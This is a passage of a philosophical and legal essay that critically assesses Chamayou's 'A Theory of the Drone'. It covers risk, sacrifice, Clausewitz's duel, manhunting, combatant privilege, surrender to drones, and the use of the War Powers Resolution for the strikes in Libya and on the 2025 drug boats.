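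A state founded on security contradicts itself when it asks its citizens to risk their lives in war. Drones seem to offer a way out that Hegel did not foresee, because the state could use them to fight without asking for this sacrifice. Chamayou thinks citizens would lose some of their power as a result. Kant had argued that a ruler needs the consent of the people who will have to fight, which lets them insist that whoever puts them in danger must answer to them. People who are in no danger can't object on this ground, though Chamayou accepts that they may have other grounds.

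I find the point about consent more convincing than the contradiction. Rousseau's answer is better than Hegel allowed, since it is reasonable to accept a small risk of death to avoid a larger one. It fails only for soldiers whom the state sends to almost certain death. The United States also ended conscription after Vietnam, long before it had armed drones, so it was already asking only volunteers to risk their lives.

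### The charge of nostalgia

Jeangène Vilmer accuses Chamayou of nostalgia for conventional war because he pays so much attention to sacrifice. He says that Chamayou favours ground operations because they allow duels and display authentic warrior virtues, and he mocks the idea that war was better when "we" died in it. In an interview, Chamayou contrasted the ethics of courage and sacrifice with an ethics of "self-preservation and more or less presumed cowardice". Jeangène Vilmer objects that wanting to stay alive is not cowardice.

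The book doesn't support the charge that Chamayou is nostalgic for military heroism. He writes that courage, sacrifice and heroism clearly served an ideological function, which was to make butchery acceptable and even glorious. He asks whether there was ever a heroic age, and he thinks military heroism was dying long before drones existed. On its decline he cites Walter Benjamin, who ridiculed writers for seeing heroism in the industrial slaughter of the First World War.

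Jeangène Vilmer's objection about cowardice is stronger. Chamayou uses the word as a reproach, but it is a reproach only to readers who still believe in the code he calls ideological. He could reply that he is holding armies to their own standards, which is a fair way to criticise an army that awards medals for bravery. But that criticism doesn't apply to someone who never admired warriors and simply wants fewer people to die. A British report of 2011, which Chamayou quotes, called the use of unmanned aircraft "in itself morally justified" because it saves the lives of aircrew. The inference is bad because the report leaves out the people on the ground, not because it leaves out courage.

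Gregory also doubts that drones are transforming military ethics as a whole. The Air Force still flies conventional strike aircraft, soldiers still fight on the ground, and the dispute over the medal showed that the Pentagon still separates distinguished service from bravery.

### Weapons as the essence of combatants

Chamayou returns to Hegel, who wrote in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that "the weapons are nothing else than the essential being of the combatants themselves" (in the English translation entitled *The Phenomenology of Mind*). Hegel adds that this being appears to both of them only reciprocally.

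Chamayou takes this to mean that people can't separate what they are from the means they use, and that a fighter learns what he is only by facing his own violence in his opponent's weapon. Drone operators never face it, so they can't learn what they are as combatants. He finds a similar lack of reciprocity in how they see their targets. They may watch a man for weeks, but he can't see them. In the French text that Gregory quotes, the two are not in "champs perceptifs réciproques", or reciprocal fields of perception. Chamayou thinks this makes killing easier.

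The sentence comes from an allegory in *The Phenomenology of Mind*, in a chapter unrelated to war. A "knight of virtue" fights the "course of the world", meaning ordinary life with its self-interest. The knight wants to bring out the good in the world by giving up everything individual. The weapons are "gifts, capacities, powers", and both sides have the same ones. The knight believes the good will win by itself, so he cannot take the fight seriously. Since he finds some good in everything he attacks, he also has to protect his enemy's weapons from his own blows. He loses, and Hegel mocks his pompous talk about humanity and sacrifice.

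This context gives Chamayou only limited support. Hegel offers the link between weapons and combatants as a general reason why the fight must end as it does, so it isn't absurd to apply it elsewhere. But reciprocity here doesn't mean that each side can kill the other, and Hegel even calls one side of the fight, the course of the world, invulnerable. His account of the struggle for recognition, earlier in the same book, would have suited Chamayou better, because there two people risk their lives against each other to become certain of who they are.

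The idea could still be true whatever Hegel meant, but MacNair's executioners are evidence against it. Nobody pointed a weapon at them, yet their nightmares suggest they understood very well what they had done.

### Kant on assassins and Lussu's refusal

Kant allowed a state under attack any means of defence except those that would make its subjects unfit to be citizens, such as using them as spies, assassins or poisoners. Chamayou takes this to mean that a state may turn its citizens into combatants but not into murderers. The limit depends on what the killing does to the person who carries it out, so it would hold even if the victim deserved to die.

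Kant's list of forbidden means also includes sharpshooters who lie in wait for the enemy. This supports Chamayou's case against drones, but it would also rule out snipers, who do run a risk and whom the laws of war allow. Kant's limit therefore can't depend only on the attacker's safety.

Chamayou makes the same point more personally through Emilio Lussu, an Italian soldier of the First World War. Lussu had an enemy in his sights and decided not to fire. He told his companion that fighting is one thing and killing a man is another, and that killing him like this would be murder. Lussu said he would not shoot a man who was alone like that, and asked whether his companion would. His companion also refused.

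Michael Walzer, who made the story well known, thinks that soldiers in such cases suddenly see a fellow human being with a right to life. The philosopher Cora Diamond objects that the soldiers themselves don't talk about rights, only about what it means to serve as a soldier. Chamayou sides with her but thinks both pay too little attention to Lussu's words. In his reading, Lussu was asking himself what he would become if he fired. Chamayou wants citizens as well as soldiers to ask this question. Amitai Etzioni, a defender of drone strikes, said that any numbness to killing would affect only a hundred or so drone pilots, not the nation. Chamayou answers with the slogan "not in our name", which American protesters used against the wars of the 2000s.

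Lussu's example doesn't quite fit an argument about risk. He was at the front, within reach of enemy guns, so he shared the danger that drone crews escape. The law allowed him to fire, but he thought it would have been murder. He held back because the man he saw was alone and not fighting at that moment. Drone crews often see their targets this way, and by Lussu's standard many of their strikes would be murder, as would many sniper shots. But a missile fired from Nevada at men who are attacking a patrol might still count as fighting.

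## Combat or manhunt: Clausewitz, combatant status and the law

Lussu told his companion that fighting is one thing and killing a man is another. To apply this distinction to drones, Chamayou needs an account of fighting, which he takes from Clausewitz, whom he has translated into French, according to Geographical Imaginations' *theory of the drone* (2013). At the start of *On War*, Clausewitz calls war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale" and pictures two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. Chamayou thinks the American campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen look more like a hunt, in which the hunter advances and the prey flees or hides.

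### The wrestlers and the hunter

In combat both sides have to fight to win, but in a manhunt only the hunter needs contact, because the hunted man wins if nobody finds him. Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 2* treats this as a more important change than the unequal strength of the two sides or the lack of territory to conquer. In *The manhunt doctrine*, a 2011 essay in English, Chamayou adds that duellists both expose themselves to danger, while a hunter sends dogs and beaters ahead so that his own life is never at risk. He calls the drone the mechanical heir of the dog of war.

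Hunting and safety don't always go together, though. The commandos who flew to Abbottabad in May 2011 were hunting Osama bin Laden, who had been hiding for almost ten years, and the people in the house could have shot them. NATO's pilots over Kosovo were nearly safe, but they were bombing an army that held ground, not tracking fugitives.

Clausewitz defines war as an act of force to make the enemy do our will. He adds that war is always a collision of two living forces, and that there would be no war if one side didn't resist at all. Danger isn't part of the definition and comes in only later, when he describes what soldiers live through. His definition therefore requires opposed wills and some resistance, but not equal exposure to death. A Taliban commander who hides from drones and sends men to bomb a convoy is resisting, even if he can never harm the drone's crew.

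Telos Press' *What Is Asymmetry in Asymmetrical Warfare?* asks how asymmetrical warfare can be war if it involves no fight. A single strike on a man who doesn't know that a drone is watching him involves no fight, but the campaign as a whole may well involve one. Phil Reynolds, a US Army officer who reviewed *A Theory of the Drone*, observes that soldiers know this pattern from irregular war, in which the hunted side only has to stay alive. Guerrillas avoided battle long before the Predator drone existed. Reynolds also recalls a mullah who complained that his side couldn't fight the bombs and asked for Americans he could kill. The mullah had the will to fight that Clausewitz requires, but he couldn't reach any Americans.

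Even a perfect definition of war wouldn't settle whether a killing is right. Police officers who shoot a hostage-taker aren't fighting a duel, yet few people would call them murderers. The word "war" matters because the law lets soldiers in a war do things it forbids almost everyone else, so a government that calls a killing an act of war is claiming that permission. But the tests lawyers use to decide whether a war exists don't come from Clausewitz.

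### What the manhunters proposed

In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of a war that required an international manhunt, and Chamayou argues that this cowboy slogan became "a state doctrine with its experts, plans and weapons". His main evidence is *Manhunting* (Crawford, 2009), a report for the US military's Joint Special Operations University. Crawford, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, wanted a national agency for finding and dealing with individual enemies.

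The report is good evidence that Americans were hunting people. Crawford counted more than 50 manhunts in American history and thought the pace had risen almost exponentially over the previous two decades. But he also complained that there was no doctrine for manhunting, so the report is poor evidence of one. The Defense Department had not even published a definition of the term. The views in the report were Crawford's own, and in the foreword a director at the university suggested that the military already had about the right mix of organisations for the job.

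Crawford's idea of a manhunt also differs from a drone campaign. In his definition, a state focuses its power on one member of a network, whom it tries to locate and then to sway, seize or, if it must, kill, so that the whole group works less well. He thought technology played only a supporting role, and that perhaps the most important lesson of past manhunts was that they could succeed without killing. His model hunters worked within reach of the people they hunted. They include Daniel Boone, who tracked his daughter's captors through the Kentucky wilderness for two days, and Billy Waugh, who found the terrorist Carlos the Jackal so that French security forces could arrest him.

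Chamayou's own note shows that the passage he quotes on hunter and prey comes from a thesis three American officers wrote at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2005, not from Crawford. The pursuer it describes wants to "engage and capture the target". A Predator cannot capture anyone, so the drone strikes differ from the officers' manhunt almost as much as from Clausewitz's duel.

Jeangène Vilmer raises another objection to the hunting image, which he says makes the drone operator into the hunter who killed Bambi's mother. He argues that an animal has done nothing to the hunter, whereas a state picks its target for what he has done, is thought to have done or might do. His example is Mullah Fazlullah, the Pakistani Taliban leader who ordered the murder of the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai.

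That is a fair point about Fazlullah, but it is much less convincing about people whom the CIA killed without knowing who they were. Jeangène Vilmer himself criticises these "signature strikes", which relied on suspicious behaviour, and mentions an attack in January 2010 on 17 men whom the CIA had seen running and doing push-ups. Once a state may kill someone for what he might do, it is eliminating people as a precaution, as Chamayou says it is.

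### Police rules and war rules

Chamayou argues that a government can legally justify a drone strike only under the rules for police or the rules for war. He thinks the American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fail under both.

Police officers must first try to arrest a suspect and, if possible, give him the chance to surrender. They may kill only if nothing else will stop an immediate threat. Chamayou quotes the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who says that police must be able to give a warning before using lethal force, and that drones can't give one. Some supporters of drones compare them to bulletproof vests, since both protect people who work for the state. Chamayou replies that an officer in a vest can still take prisoners, while a drone crew can only shoot to kill or do nothing.

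I think this is a very good reply, but it changes the complaint. Chamayou objects here that the drone leaves its users no option short of killing, and that objection would still stand if the crew were in danger. An officer in a good vest may also be much safer than the suspect, and Chamayou does not object to that.

Chamayou overstates his case when he says that a drone cannot comply with police rules at all. A drone can't arrest anyone, but neither can a police sniper on a roof, who may lawfully shoot a hostage-taker who is about to kill a hostage. A drone crew could be in the same position if it saw a man about to set off a bomb in a crowd. Such cases would justify a few strikes, but not a campaign against people on a list.

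Paul Kahn concludes in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* that an army that faces no risk may only police its enemies. To follow police rules, a state has to send people who can make arrests, and those people can get shot. A state that used drones to remove the risk to its own side would therefore have to bring some of that risk back.

Under the laws of war, soldiers may shoot an enemy fighter without first trying to arrest him. But these laws apply only in an armed conflict, and fighting between a state and an armed group counts as one only if it is sustained and takes place in an identifiable area. According to Chamayou, the manhunt replaces that area with the hunted person, who carries around "a kind of little halo denoting a personal hostility zone". Chamayou relies on O'Connell, who wrote in 2009 that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan because there was no intense fighting between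 organised armed groups.

Jeangène Vilmer gives figures, for another purpose, that make it hard to accept that Pakistan was at peace in 2009. Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010, the Pakistani air force dropped 10,600 bombs on the north-western tribal areas. A battle in the Swat valley in the spring and summer of 2009 killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. Pakistan was clearly fighting a war with the Taliban on its own soil. Chamayou therefore can't dismiss the laws of war simply by saying that the country was at peace, although this doesn't make the United States a party to that war.

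American officials avoided choosing between the rules of war and those of policing. In 2010, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said the strikes were lawful as part of an armed conflict or as self-defence, without saying which rules applied to which strikes. He also denied that they were assassinations (Kahn 2011). Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, objected that the two sets of rules are radically different. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who supported the strikes, proposed a third legal category, a right of self-defence free of the usual restrictions. Chamayou sees this as a hybrid that would combine the permissions of war and policing without the duties of either.

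Crawford's legal argument shows how easily that can happen. To justify manhunting, he cites both police officers who kill hostage-takers and the 2001 law in which Congress authorised force against the organisations and people behind the September 11 attacks. Israel's Supreme Court had called for an independent investigation after every targeted killing. Crawford preferred the American standard for police shootings, under which courts judge a shooting by what a reasonable officer would have done at the scene. But courts are lenient with police partly because an officer may have only seconds to decide, whereas a drone crew may have watched its target for days.

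### Who has combatant privilege

Combatant privilege is a lawful combatant's immunity from prosecution for killing within the laws of war. In a war between states, it belongs to members of the armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. The Third Geneva Convention also covers militias that have a responsible commander, wear a recognisable sign, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. None of these conditions requires a fighter to face personal danger. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* bases the immunity on combatant status and obedience to the laws of war, so a missile crew in a bunker has the same privilege as an infantryman in a trench.

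In Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), Kahn argues that "the reciprocity of threat grounds the doctrine of the combatant's privilege". Reciprocal risk may be the reason for the rule, but a rule can apply where its reason doesn't. Speed limits exist because fast cars kill people, yet a driver who speeds on an empty road still breaks the law. If Kahn is right, riskless war gives states a reason to change the law on combatants, but it doesn't follow that drone crews have already lost their immunity.

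The wars Chamayou writes about raise a more serious problem for him. In a conflict between a state and an armed group, the group's fighters have no combatant privilege, because states didn't want to give rebels a right to kill soldiers. US forces captured Omar Khadr, a Canadian, in Afghanistan when he was 15. Prosecutors at Guantánamo charged him with murder for throwing a grenade that killed an American soldier during a firefight. Khadr had been close enough to the Americans to kill one and to get shot himself, so both sides were at risk, but the United States denied that he had the same right to kill as its soldiers did.

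Al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban therefore never had the legal licence to kill that Chamayou says drones make worthless. He could answer that the law should have given it to them, since the tacit pact applies regardless of who is in the right. But then he would be objecting to a rule that states adopted decades before the Predator drone was armed.

The CIA's drone operators raise a different problem because they are civilians. Chamayou cites O'Connell's view that they "have no right to participate in hostilities" and may face criminal charges. In the book, he says that taking part would be a war crime. The more usual view is that civilians who fight only lack immunity, so Pakistan, for instance, could try them for murder under its own law. On either view, their legal status doesn't depend on whether they are in danger. A CIA officer who fought in Waziristan with a rifle would also lack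 immunity, while an Air Force pilot flying drones from Nevada would have it in a war between states.

### Surrendering to a drone

Chamayou's claim that a drone can only kill or do nothing was already too strong when he made it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed Pioneer drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took him prisoner. By then, Ukraine had published instructions for surrendering to drones. In July 2025, one of its brigades announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in an attack that used only drones and ground robots.

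The laws of war forbid attacks on anyone who clearly shows that he wants to surrender. A drone crew can hold its fire if it sees a man in a trench raise his hands, but an artillery crew shelling the trench from ten kilometres away usually can't see him. In this respect the drone may be the more humane weapon.

But the soldier near Bakhmut could see the drone, and Ukrainian troops were close enough for him to walk to. A man in Waziristan might not know that a Reaper several kilometres up was aiming at him, and even if he had known, no American unit was nearby to accept his surrender. Chamayou's description is accurate for Pakistan, but mainly because the United States used drones there without troops who could take prisoners.

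### "Hostilities" without danger

The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress hasn't authorised. When that period ran out during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that there were no hostilities. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the president was acting lawfully because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. According to Lawfare's summary, he said that American forces had suffered no casualties, nor any serious risk of them, since moving to a supporting role under NATO.

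According to CBS News, Senator Richard Lugar disagreed and pointed to reports of strikes by American warplanes. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the administration was also in the odd position of accepting that its forces were in an "armed conflict" but not in "hostilities". Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought that Koh struggled with the argument that armed conflict implies hostilities. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, Koh (2011) replied that the idea of hostilities in the international laws of war had not generally determined the word's meaning in the American statute.

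Koh's answer is not absurd, since the same word can mean different things in two laws with different purposes. The laws of war protect the people whom an army may harm, while Congress passed the War Powers Resolution largely because presidents had sent Americans to die in Vietnam. But the Libya case confirms Chamayou's fear that citizens who risk nothing in a war lose their say over it, and does so better than anything in his book. The US government gave the safety of its own forces as one reason it didn't need Congress's consent to go on bombing.

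The Trump administration took this further. In September 2025, American forces began to destroy boats that it said were carrying drugs, at first in the Caribbean. Drones carried out many of the strikes. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in early November, it argued that the strikes were not hostilities because the crews couldn't endanger American personnel.

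In Libya, the two legal positions could both be true, because Muammar Gaddafi's army was fighting a war against rebels while posing little danger to American pilots. The positions are much harder to reconcile in the case of the boats, because an armed conflict requires fighting between two sides. If the people on the boats couldn't threaten American forces and weren't shooting at anyone, it is hard to see what fighting there was. The Coast Guard had also been stopping such boats and arresting their crews for decades, so capture was possible.

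This is the clearest case of the hybrid Chamayou described. The administration said it was at war so that it could kill suspects without trying to arrest them, then argued that Congress didn't need to approve because the victims couldn't fight back.

### Whether the drone or the policy is to blame

Jeangène Vilmer says his most fundamental criticism is that Chamayou wrote a book against the American policy of targeted killing and mistook it for a book about drones. A state can also carry out targeted killings with snipers, commandos, aeroplanes or polonium, and it can use drones for other purposes. In Libya, French surveillance drones found men who were firing rockets at inhabited areas, so that fighter jets could attack them. He compares Chamayou's book to one about Russian cyberattacks titled *A Theory of the Computer*.

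Much of the legal argument supports him. The CIA's civilian status, the doubtful claim of an armed conflict and the lack of troops to take prisoners all result from decisions in Washington. A Tomahawk strike, like a drone strike, gives no chance to arrest anyone. The boat strikes would be no more lawful if crewed aircraft had carried out all of them.

But a weapon can make a policy much easier to carry out. A Tomahawk can't circle over a house for days until one particular man comes out, and a commando team can't watch the house that long without risking capture. By Jeangène Vilmer's own account, the point of the armed drone is that it both finds the target and fires. This makes it unusually good for killing individuals in countries where a state has no troops, and Chamayou is right to treat that as a fact about the weapon.

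Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2014 that Britain had armed Reapers without adopting the American strategy. In August 2015, a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet approved any military action. This was a single strike rather than a campaign, and Britain also had manned jets in the region, but the strike suggests that the temptation is not unique to the United States.

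Michael Walzer, who accepts drone strikes under strict conditions, warned in a passage quoted by Jeangène Vilmer that the rules for using drones would probably keep getting looser because drones work so well. The rules can also become stricter. American strikes in Pakistan fell from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012, although the United States still had the same drones.
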